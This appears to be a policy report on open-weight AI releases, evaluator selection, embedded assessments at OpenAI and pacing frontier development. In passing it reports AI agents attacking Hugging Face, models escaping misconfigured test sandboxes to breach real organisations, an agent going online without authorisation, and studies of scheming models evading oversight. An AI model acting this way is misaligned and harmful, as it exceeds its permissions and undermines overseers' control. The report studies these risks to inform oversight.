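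Missing a dangerous ability can do more harm when a model's release cannot be reversed. Suppose two developers run the same tests on equally capable models, both miss the same dangerous ability, and misuse of each model causes the same amount of harm each month. The closed developer notices after one month and withdraws its model. The open-weight developer cannot do this, so the harm continues for two years until defences catch up, and the total is 24 times as large. To keep the expected harm equal, the open-weight developer's tests would have to be 24 times less likely to miss the ability.

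If a rival would have published a similar model four months later anyway, the first developer added only four months of harm, four times as much as the closed developer's mistake caused. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for a model well ahead of anything people can already download, and much weaker for one with many close competitors.

An open model is more susceptible to misuse than a closed one of equal ability, as even the guest author at AI Frontiers accepts. Critics of stricter treatment sometimes deny that open weights are riskier at all. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* calls the idea that they are inherently dangerous misguided, and considers government restrictions the greater threat to innovation and liberty. A small open model can be safer than a powerful closed one, but the relevant comparison is between models of equal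 ability.

Open-weight developers need not face stricter evaluations for every kind of risk. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their open-weight framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. For that risk, a developer could use the same tests whether or not it planned to publish. For misuse, they consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open release. They also want developers to test again after any major change to the training, the tools or the form of release. A company that first sold access to a closed model would then need to test it again before publishing the weights.

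### Marginal risk as a policy test

Judging open weights by their marginal risk became a prominent idea in 2024. As Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Kapoor and colleagues argued that year that the risk of an open model should be measured against the substitutes people already have. They were responding to a debate in which people who warned about open models often described what a model could do without comparing it to a search engine or an existing model. Epoch AI estimated at the time that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. With a gap that wide, publishing another open model rarely seemed to change much.

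The gap is now about four months, and the test has become harder to apply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives an example from gpt-oss. On a benchmark of practical biological knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. OpenAI could therefore say that its release added little risk. But the best models on that benchmark were within five points of the estimated level of human experts, so the total risk could be high even if the release added little to it. A rule based only on marginal risk would also have the moving baseline problem.

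The choice of substitute matters as much as the size of the gap. A closed model with filters and account checks may be a good substitute for a company writing software, but it is a poor one for someone planning an attack. Commey's model accounts for this by asking how long skilled attackers, casual attackers and defenders would each otherwise wait for a usable alternative. Skilled attackers might steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while casual attackers rely on whatever is easy to get. Defenders include volunteer software maintainers.

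If a group obtains substitutes for a model at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the group the model without that wait, so release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's ability, where q is how useful the model is to it. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait just over a year on average for a substitute and defenders about 17 months.

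After one year, 39% of skilled attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. If the model were equally useful to both, immediate release would help defenders more. But casual attackers have almost no substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Whether release is a good idea depends on how much harm casual attackers could do and how many defenders would use the model.

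Commey does not claim to have settled this, and his rates are assumed, not measured. When he varied 13 inputs, each of the four policies he compared, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, came out best for some values. The results also depended heavily on the range of values he allowed. The model is most useful as a list of what a developer should find out before claiming that a release adds little risk.

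### Intermediate designs applied to one model

Several proposals look for an option between full publication and permanent secrecy. To compare them, suppose that an American start-up wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained. Capability tests have confirmed that the model matches Claude Mythos 5.2 at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it needs a powerful server to run. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved, and no open-weight model is close to it.

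**Tiered release.** Özcan and colleagues would let developers release most models openly, as usual. Above a safety threshold, a developer could let only approved researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. It could also offer a sandbox for researchers to experiment with the model without receiving the weights. The start-up's model would probably be above the threshold.

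The medical comparison has a weakness here, because a single leaked copy of the weights would give everyone the whole model. The sandbox is safer for a model this capable, but it would not suit a hospital that wants to keep sensitive records on its own machines. Özcan and colleagues also admit that some future models may not fit any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

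**Capability thresholds.** Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green models can be released in full, and yellow models need a staged or restricted release. Red models have crossed a defined danger threshold, so the developer suspends publication while it reassesses them. The zone depends partly on how well society could absorb the harm. The start-up's model might be red today and yellow in a year, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

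However, the same framework also recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and only standardised evaluation for those that match it. The start-up's model matches Mythos, so it would get the lighter review, even though publishing it would give everyone an ability that Anthropic reserves for approved customers. For a dangerous ability, it would make more sense to compare the model with what the public can already use.

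**Staged release.** The start-up could give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights on a fixed date. In Commey's model, this gives defenders a real head start only if they install their protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average and skilled attackers obtain substitutes at his assumed rate, the defenders' chance of finishing in time depends on the delay as follows.

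| Delay before public release | Chance that selected defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14% |
| Three months | 57% |
| Six months | 74% |
| No public release | 81% |

On these assumptions, the two weeks that Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3 would be far too short for the start-up's model. Waiting longer than six months would help the selected defenders little, because some attackers will always find another route. But casual attackers and all the other defenders would get the model on the day of publication.

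**Delayed publication.** The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations. The proposal would suit Anthropic better than the start-up, which may have little use for antitrust protection.

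Under such a trade, Anthropic might publish a model somewhat weaker than Mythos after a delay. Buyers could plan around the schedule, but a model that the evaluation found dangerous would not be released even if its date had arrived. The institute concedes that few models would be suitable, because each has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and not too helpful to companies that want to copy the developer's work. If a model's value comes from its hacking ability, there could be no suitable models until defences improve.

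Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay American developers for frontier open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He thinks the scheme would need tens of billions of dollars. A developer could still publish its model immediately, but it would not be paid if the model failed the safety standard.

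The payment should depend on the results of worst-case fine-tuning, not on how often the model refuses. The developer would receive it only after paying for its tests, although the promise of payment might help the developer borrow. It would be cheaper for CAISI to run the expensive tests itself for developers that can't afford them.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could narrow some of these disputes, but most of them also involve a choice about what matters more.

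| Dispute | The factual part | The value part |
|---|---|---|
| Does release help attackers or defenders more? | How soon each group would get a substitute and put it to use | How many prevented attacks would justify one that the release made possible |
| How much risk does a release add? | What the model and its rivals can do after the same fine-tuning | Whether to accept a danger because somebody else has already created it |
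| Would testing harm American developers? | How long tests take, and whether customers leave during the delay | How much safety to trade for a national lead |
| Do open weights spread power? | Who can afford to run the largest models, and who profits from them | How much misuse to tolerate in order to limit the power of a few companies |

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how well safeguards for open-weight models will work and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones. This is partly because few developers run the necessary tests, as Paskov and colleagues found. Exempting open-weight developers from evaluation would therefore reduce the evidence for judging whether the exemption was wise.

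Even good tests will sometimes give inconclusive results, and people will disagree about what to do with them. The guest author at AI Frontiers would allow release by default and restrict a powerful model only on confident evidence that its risks are unacceptable and that no measure with fewer drawbacks would address them. Özcan and colleagues would allow release only on credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. If the start-up's tests had left it unclear whether the model could carry out a serious attack, the start-up could publish the model under the first rule but not the second.

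## How are trusted evaluators chosen?

A developer usually chooses the outsiders who test its unreleased models and decides what they can see and publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, are useful but fall well short of that promise. Anyone can test published weights and write about the results without approval, but they can start only after the release and lack the training records. An open-weight developer that wants trusted results before release therefore has to select evaluators too, often with less money to pay them.

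### What to look for in an evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on who funds and owns it. An organisation that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason not to upset that developer, even if its staff are honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. It also proposes standard terms for audits, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

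An evaluator's competence is harder to judge from outside. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. A less skilled team might have stopped at the first conclusion and called the product safe.

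An evaluator also needs good security, because it may hold unreleased weights or know how to get past a model's filters. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator working for several developers could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

Access includes time as well as files. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers in a hurry can miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they have no time to recheck a surprising result.

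Finally, an evaluator should be free to publish what it finds, including the limits on its work. Otherwise a developer could advertise the good results and withhold the rest.

No evaluator is likely to have all these qualities in full, because some of them conflict. An evaluator with more access sees more of the developer's secrets, so the developer will want to remove more from the published report. Experience can also reduce independence. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming (secretly working against their developers). That makes Apollo better qualified to assess OpenAI's models, but it also gives Apollo a working relationship to protect. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money is more independent of the developer, but it then depends on donors and may not be able to afford enough staff.

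### Five ways of choosing

The table compares the main arrangements. The entries for a state registry and an industry body describe the usual design, since details vary.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract allows | The evaluator, often after the developer has requested redactions |
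| Government institute, such as CAISI or UK AISI | The government | Taxpayers | Models that developers submit, and any public weights | The institute, though governments can keep results private |
| State registry (California's AB 1405 and SB 813) | The state decides who is eligible; the developer usually picks from the list | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Depends on the contract and the law |
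| Industry body | Its member companies | Its members | What the members agree to share | The body, under its members' rules |
| Self-selected testers of public weights | The testers | The testers or their funders | The weights, but not the training data or internal records | The testers |

Evaluators chosen by the developer can get the most information, because the developer can give them access to any file. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside teams apply their own methods. The developer still decides which evaluators to invite back.

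A government institute doesn't depend on developers for revenue, but it may have political aims. CAISI also has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, because its agreements with them are voluntary.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and collect reports of misconduct. Such a register helps developers avoid auditors with bad records, but it provides little evidence of whether an auditor can judge a model's knowledge of virology.

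SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify developers' models against safety standards. Certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. That would have been a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for whichever organisation granted it most easily, so the state would have had to check the certifiers' work as well as their applications. A certificate would also have been less informative for an open-weight model, because it would have described the original weights and not the altered copies.

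Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check on auditors for the whole industry. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is sensible, although many of its 48 contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing and could gain from more auditing. The paper says that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

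An industry body could spread the cost of testing among its members and set a common method, as the Open Secure AI Alliance is trying to do with Model Risk Bench. But companies would then be writing the rules for their own inspection. Evaluators have their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to carry out the assessment. A small evaluator can cite the standard when a large company offers less.

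### How much access, and how much assurance?

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, based partly on what evaluators and developers have already tried. Each level combines access to the model with information about it. They use "white-box" only for access to the model, and count training data and internal test results as information.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
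|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk new model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full internal access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A very large advance, or a release decision that depends on the results |

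They match these levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods as appropriate access. A third part of their scheme is the length of access before release, which ranges from none to more than 20 working days.

Published weights give everyone AL3 access to the model, but many developers publish only about as much information as AL1 requires, so their releases do not fit any one level. A regulator that asked only for "white-box access" could treat an open-weight developer as fully compliant even though outsiders still lacked information they needed.

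The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the peak of current practice, recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company.

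AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require the auditor to take even less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet. An auditor would need, for example, a way to establish that the company had shown it every relevant training run. Proof of training, one of the open problems that Casper and colleagues describe, might eventually help.

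A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator full internal access to one model for a month but privately uses a more capable version. The evaluator could do AL3 work on the first model and still know very little about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as models. They also want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A conclusion about an open-weight model's original weights can last for years, but one about its risk may lapse as soon as someone connects the model to better tools.

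### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. The pledges came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses that attack to explain why outsiders need to work inside a developer. Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the problems behind the attack arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before the public gets it. The danger depends partly on whether the company's monitoring works, which testers cannot learn by questioning a finished model.

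*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended that developers start embedded assessments at once. It called for continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessments would cover how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The assessments would also need a clear route for raising disagreements. When evaluators work on site, the developer can show them sensitive material without sending it elsewhere.

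OpenAI set out its own terms the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas for outside assessors and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such short delays are common in computer security and prevent attackers from using a flaw before it is fixed. A company can also use them to postpone bad news, so the terms should include a deadline.

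Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the pledges might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four assessors. Two of them, Apollo and METR, were already well-known evaluators. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

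| Assessor | Task | Access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves the staff Apollo can speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, test its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
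| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw written reasoning, and selected tests and records | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internals during training to find and correct problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

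OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company also linked the programme to the White House Accord, which requires an external auditor or evaluator.

Apollo's task best shows what an embedded evaluator can do. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Someone with only the finished model could work on the second claim and perhaps the fourth, but the first and third require records that only OpenAI has.

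Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

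Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. Transluce will tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

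The right to disclose a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to hide one, but it does not give the evaluator the missing evidence. For example, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, but readers would probably still not know what the employee had said.

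### Does this keep the promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access OpenAI gave evaluators falls well short of what Altman promised. He thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves some credit, since nobody forced it to do this. He accepts that the agreements may satisfy the Accord, but he suspects OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge because it cited only the Accord. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

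The published terms support his main point. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint might well keep quiet.

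OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other staff. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting small, and even real employees cannot open every file in a large company, but it is a weaker defence of promising employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". Korbak is well informed because of that role, but he is not neutral, since OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

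Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disputes that the assessments are independent. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It objects that OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and has the final say over much of what they can investigate. A company with valuable secrets has good reasons to screen visitors, but control over the investigation is a more serious problem because OpenAI could steer assessors away from where problems are most likely.

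Too little time can make an outside investigation less careful. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, after an initial offer of two. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four-month pilot should allow more careful work, but neither it nor Transluce's six weeks provides the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

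Goodfire's agreement is different. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, which seems right because Goodfire will help OpenAI correct its models and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which counts in favour of its independence. Even so, a company that helps repair a model should not be the only one to judge whether the repair worked.

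Together, the agreements probably give assessors access to more private information than AAL-1 does. They do not clearly reach AAL-2, because OpenAI still selects much of the evidence and each assessor sees only part of the company. Transluce's terms give it no say over whether OpenAI continues training or releases a model, so its influence depends on the board committee and public opinion.

OpenAI's agreements are the best-documented result of the September pledges. Anthropic's promise came first and raises the same questions about who approves the evaluators, which staff they can speak to and what they can publish.

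### When the test itself causes harm

An independent, well-informed evaluator can still cause an accident. Irregular tests models' hacking skills for several developers, and its misconfigured test system let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 into an outside company's systems. ITPro also named Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

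Irregular is a capable tester. It worked out that GLM-5.3 was reproducing memorized code when it appeared to be finding flaws, which a less careful team could have missed. But designing a hard test and containing the model being tested take different skills, so a developer choosing an evaluator should ask for evidence of both. The developer could have a second team try to reach the internet from the test system before any model runs in it, then record all traffic during the test so that someone can stop it quickly.

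The incidents also show the danger of relying on a few evaluators. When several developers hire the same company, a fault in its systems can affect them all. Having more evaluators would reduce this risk, provided the new ones were competent too.

If evaluators worked on the developer's premises, the developer's security team could watch the test. This would not remove the risk, since one of OpenAI's own agents went online without authorisation in September.

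Containment is a particular problem for published weights, because nobody vets the people who test them. A student can download a capable model, give it hacking tools and run it on a badly isolated computer. Public institutes could help by offering free test environments that experts have checked. However, Frontier Security was using software from UK AISI when Kimi K3 got online. A shared environment can also spread faults, so users would still have to check their own set-up.

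### Choosing evaluators for an open-weight release

Before publication, an open-weight developer can give an evaluator the weights without building a special service for outside access. A leak would usually do less commercial damage than at a closed developer, because everyone will have the weights within weeks. But it would prevent the developer from cancelling the release if the evaluator found something alarming. Evaluators who do worst-case fine-tuning have an even greater duty to protect their copy, because it may be more dangerous than the version the developer plans to publish.

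For a very large model, the evaluator may have to use the developer's machines, as few outside organisations have enough hardware. Working there would also give the evaluator easier access to training records, which stay private after the weights are released. An embedded evaluator at Moonshot could have compared K3.1 Pro with the unrestricted version to check how much removing cybersecurity data had weakened it.

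Time is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's schedule for K3.1 Pro left eight working days for outside tests before the weights came out, and Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 left about ten. Both fall well short of the 20 working days at the upper end of Charnock and colleagues' scale. A developer could start the evaluation on an earlier checkpoint, then use the last days to check whether the results still hold for the final version.

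OpenAI's publication terms would need changes for an open release, because nobody can recall the weights. The agreement should say what happens to the release date if the evaluator finds a serious problem. A rule like the one that stops Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models could also prevent the public from ever learning about bad results that persuaded the developer to keep the model private. The evaluator should at least be able to report such results to a government institute or the developer's board.

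A small developer can run Model Risk Bench for free but may need help paying for worst-case fine-tuning. Transluce's refusal of payment shows that donors can sometimes cover an evaluator's staff costs. But OpenAI still pays for the computing power, which a start-up may be unable to afford.

A shared fund, paid for by larger developers, cloud companies or the government, could cover the costs of evaluation. The fund should also choose the evaluator, because developers may all choose one known to be lenient. If the fund assigned one of five evaluators at random, each developer would have only a one in five chance of getting the lenient one, and that evaluator would gain no extra business from its reputation. The fund would still need to match evaluators to the work, since an expert in hacking may know little about biology.

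The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai may not want to show unreleased models or training records to an American government institute. But foreign customers may distrust a Chinese evaluator they know little about, or one that publishes its own models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does.

China's draft export controls could make foreign testing harder, because they are stricter about private installations abroad than about publishing weights. If officials treated a foreign evaluator like a customer, Moonshot could find it easier to publish the weights than to share them privately with one evaluator. An exception for safety evaluations would solve this, although the Chinese government might want to approve the evaluator.

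In the meantime, foreign evaluators can test the model through the developer's own service, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but this limits what they can test. A better arrangement would pair a Chinese evaluator with a foreign one. The Chinese team could examine the weights and records before release, using tests both teams had agreed on, and the foreign team could repeat the tests on the weights afterwards. If the results differed, both teams would have to explain why. Repeating the tests would check the Chinese team's measurements, but not its interpretation of the training records.

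Publishers that fund tests or own hosts can have conflicts of interest. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, helped to create Model Risk Bench and is buying Hugging Face, which stores its competitors' weights. Nvidia could gain from tests that suit its own models, and Hugging Face may find it harder to criticise its new owner, though none of this shows that Nvidia has influenced a result. Closed developers have conflicts too. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 came close to its own Mythos at building attacks, a finding that would support tighter rules on a competitor.

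Disclosing financial ties, as Brundage and colleagues propose, is a good start, and the disclosure should cover ownership and free computing power as well as fees. Public weights add protection because a competitor or a university can repeat a suspicious test on exactly the same model, but only if the original tester publishes the method and settings. A repeat test also comes too late to affect the release, so a developer with a large stake in the result has the most reason to let someone else choose the evaluator while the weights are still private.

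## Can frontier development be paced while weights are released?

Closed developers could slow frontier development while others publish weights, but one of those others might take the lead within months if they kept going at full speed. Estimates put the best open-weight models roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test and the date. No one has measured how fast the followers would move with nobody ahead of them, so it is unclear how long a pause could last. The lag also limits how long a closed developer can keep a dangerous ability from the public by restricting access to it.

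### What the pacing proposals ask for

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and rules needed to slow progress across the whole industry. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks many opponents ignored this distinction (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

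In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies should slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under its three-step plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

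Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models. He proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he calls a full stop or pause in training infeasible and undesirable.

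### Open weights and China in the proposals

The employees' letter does not mention open weights or China. It refers only to the competitive pressure on "each company—and country". The omission probably made the letter easier to sign, but it leaves open whether the tools would have to work on developers who publish their weights.

Amodei says little about open weights in the list of principles in his second essay, and the three steps in his first essay sort developers by country, not by how they release their models. He had set out his view of open weights in a July statement from Anthropic. He opposes banning them and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He adds that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to agree to them.

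Competition with China limits how far he would slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his main requests as keeping advanced chips from China, stopping chip smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation.

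Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. This weakens the argument, because without a number, people can use the lead as a reason to put off slowing down, however large it becomes.

Companies that publish weights responded differently to the pacing letter. OpenAI endorsed it only days after signing the industry letter in support of open weights, and said it hoped to develop the tools with other companies and "the open-source community". Several senior Meta researchers signed the pacing letter, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote two weeks later that delaying American releases by even a month could be risky. Mowshowitz noticed that few xAI staff had signed the pacing letter.

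*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, published in Global Times, quotes Chinese criticism from academics and a technology commentator, not from Moonshot or DeepSeek. The commentator, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The two aims are compatible in principle, since countries have negotiated arms limits with rivals they were also trying to outcompete. But Chinese officials have less reason to accept a limit that would preserve an American lead.

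### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The main estimates measure it in different ways.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open weights | Best open-weight and closed models on its index of many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
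| Epoch AI, by country | Chinese and American models on the same index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, a month later | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Epoch's two averages differ partly because they cover different sets of models. One uses the best open-weight model from any country, while the other uses Chinese models, including those whose weights are private.

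Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found that closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long as open models', a gap of 0.8 doublings. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and a few new models could change either trend.

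*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of individual releases as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps them comparable over time. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

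A model's lag behind the frontier is shortest on the day of its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did not change after 4 November, so its lag grew by one day each day and reached 93 days on 3 December. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. Quoting only release-day figures makes open-weight developers look closer to the frontier than they are most of the time. The figure also depends on which day counts as the release, because Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, when the model was only 52 days behind.

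Both of Raschka's figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's best score. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 368, and K3.1 Pro had 337. The 93-day figure does not show when an open-weight model will score 368. One extra point on a benchmark can also move a model's lag by weeks, because new models are released at intervals and the extra point can match the model with a different closed release.

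The choice of benchmark can change the measured gap between models even more. In September, Mozilla found that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

At the start of September, the main Artificial Analysis index showed a three-point gap between the best closed and open models. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, an 18-point gap. Some of the change reflects better closed models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests in its index. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

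All these comparisons depend on public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which is the author's personal estimate. Private models matter for pacing because a company that pauses would stop at its best internal model rather than the one it sells.

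### If the leaders stopped

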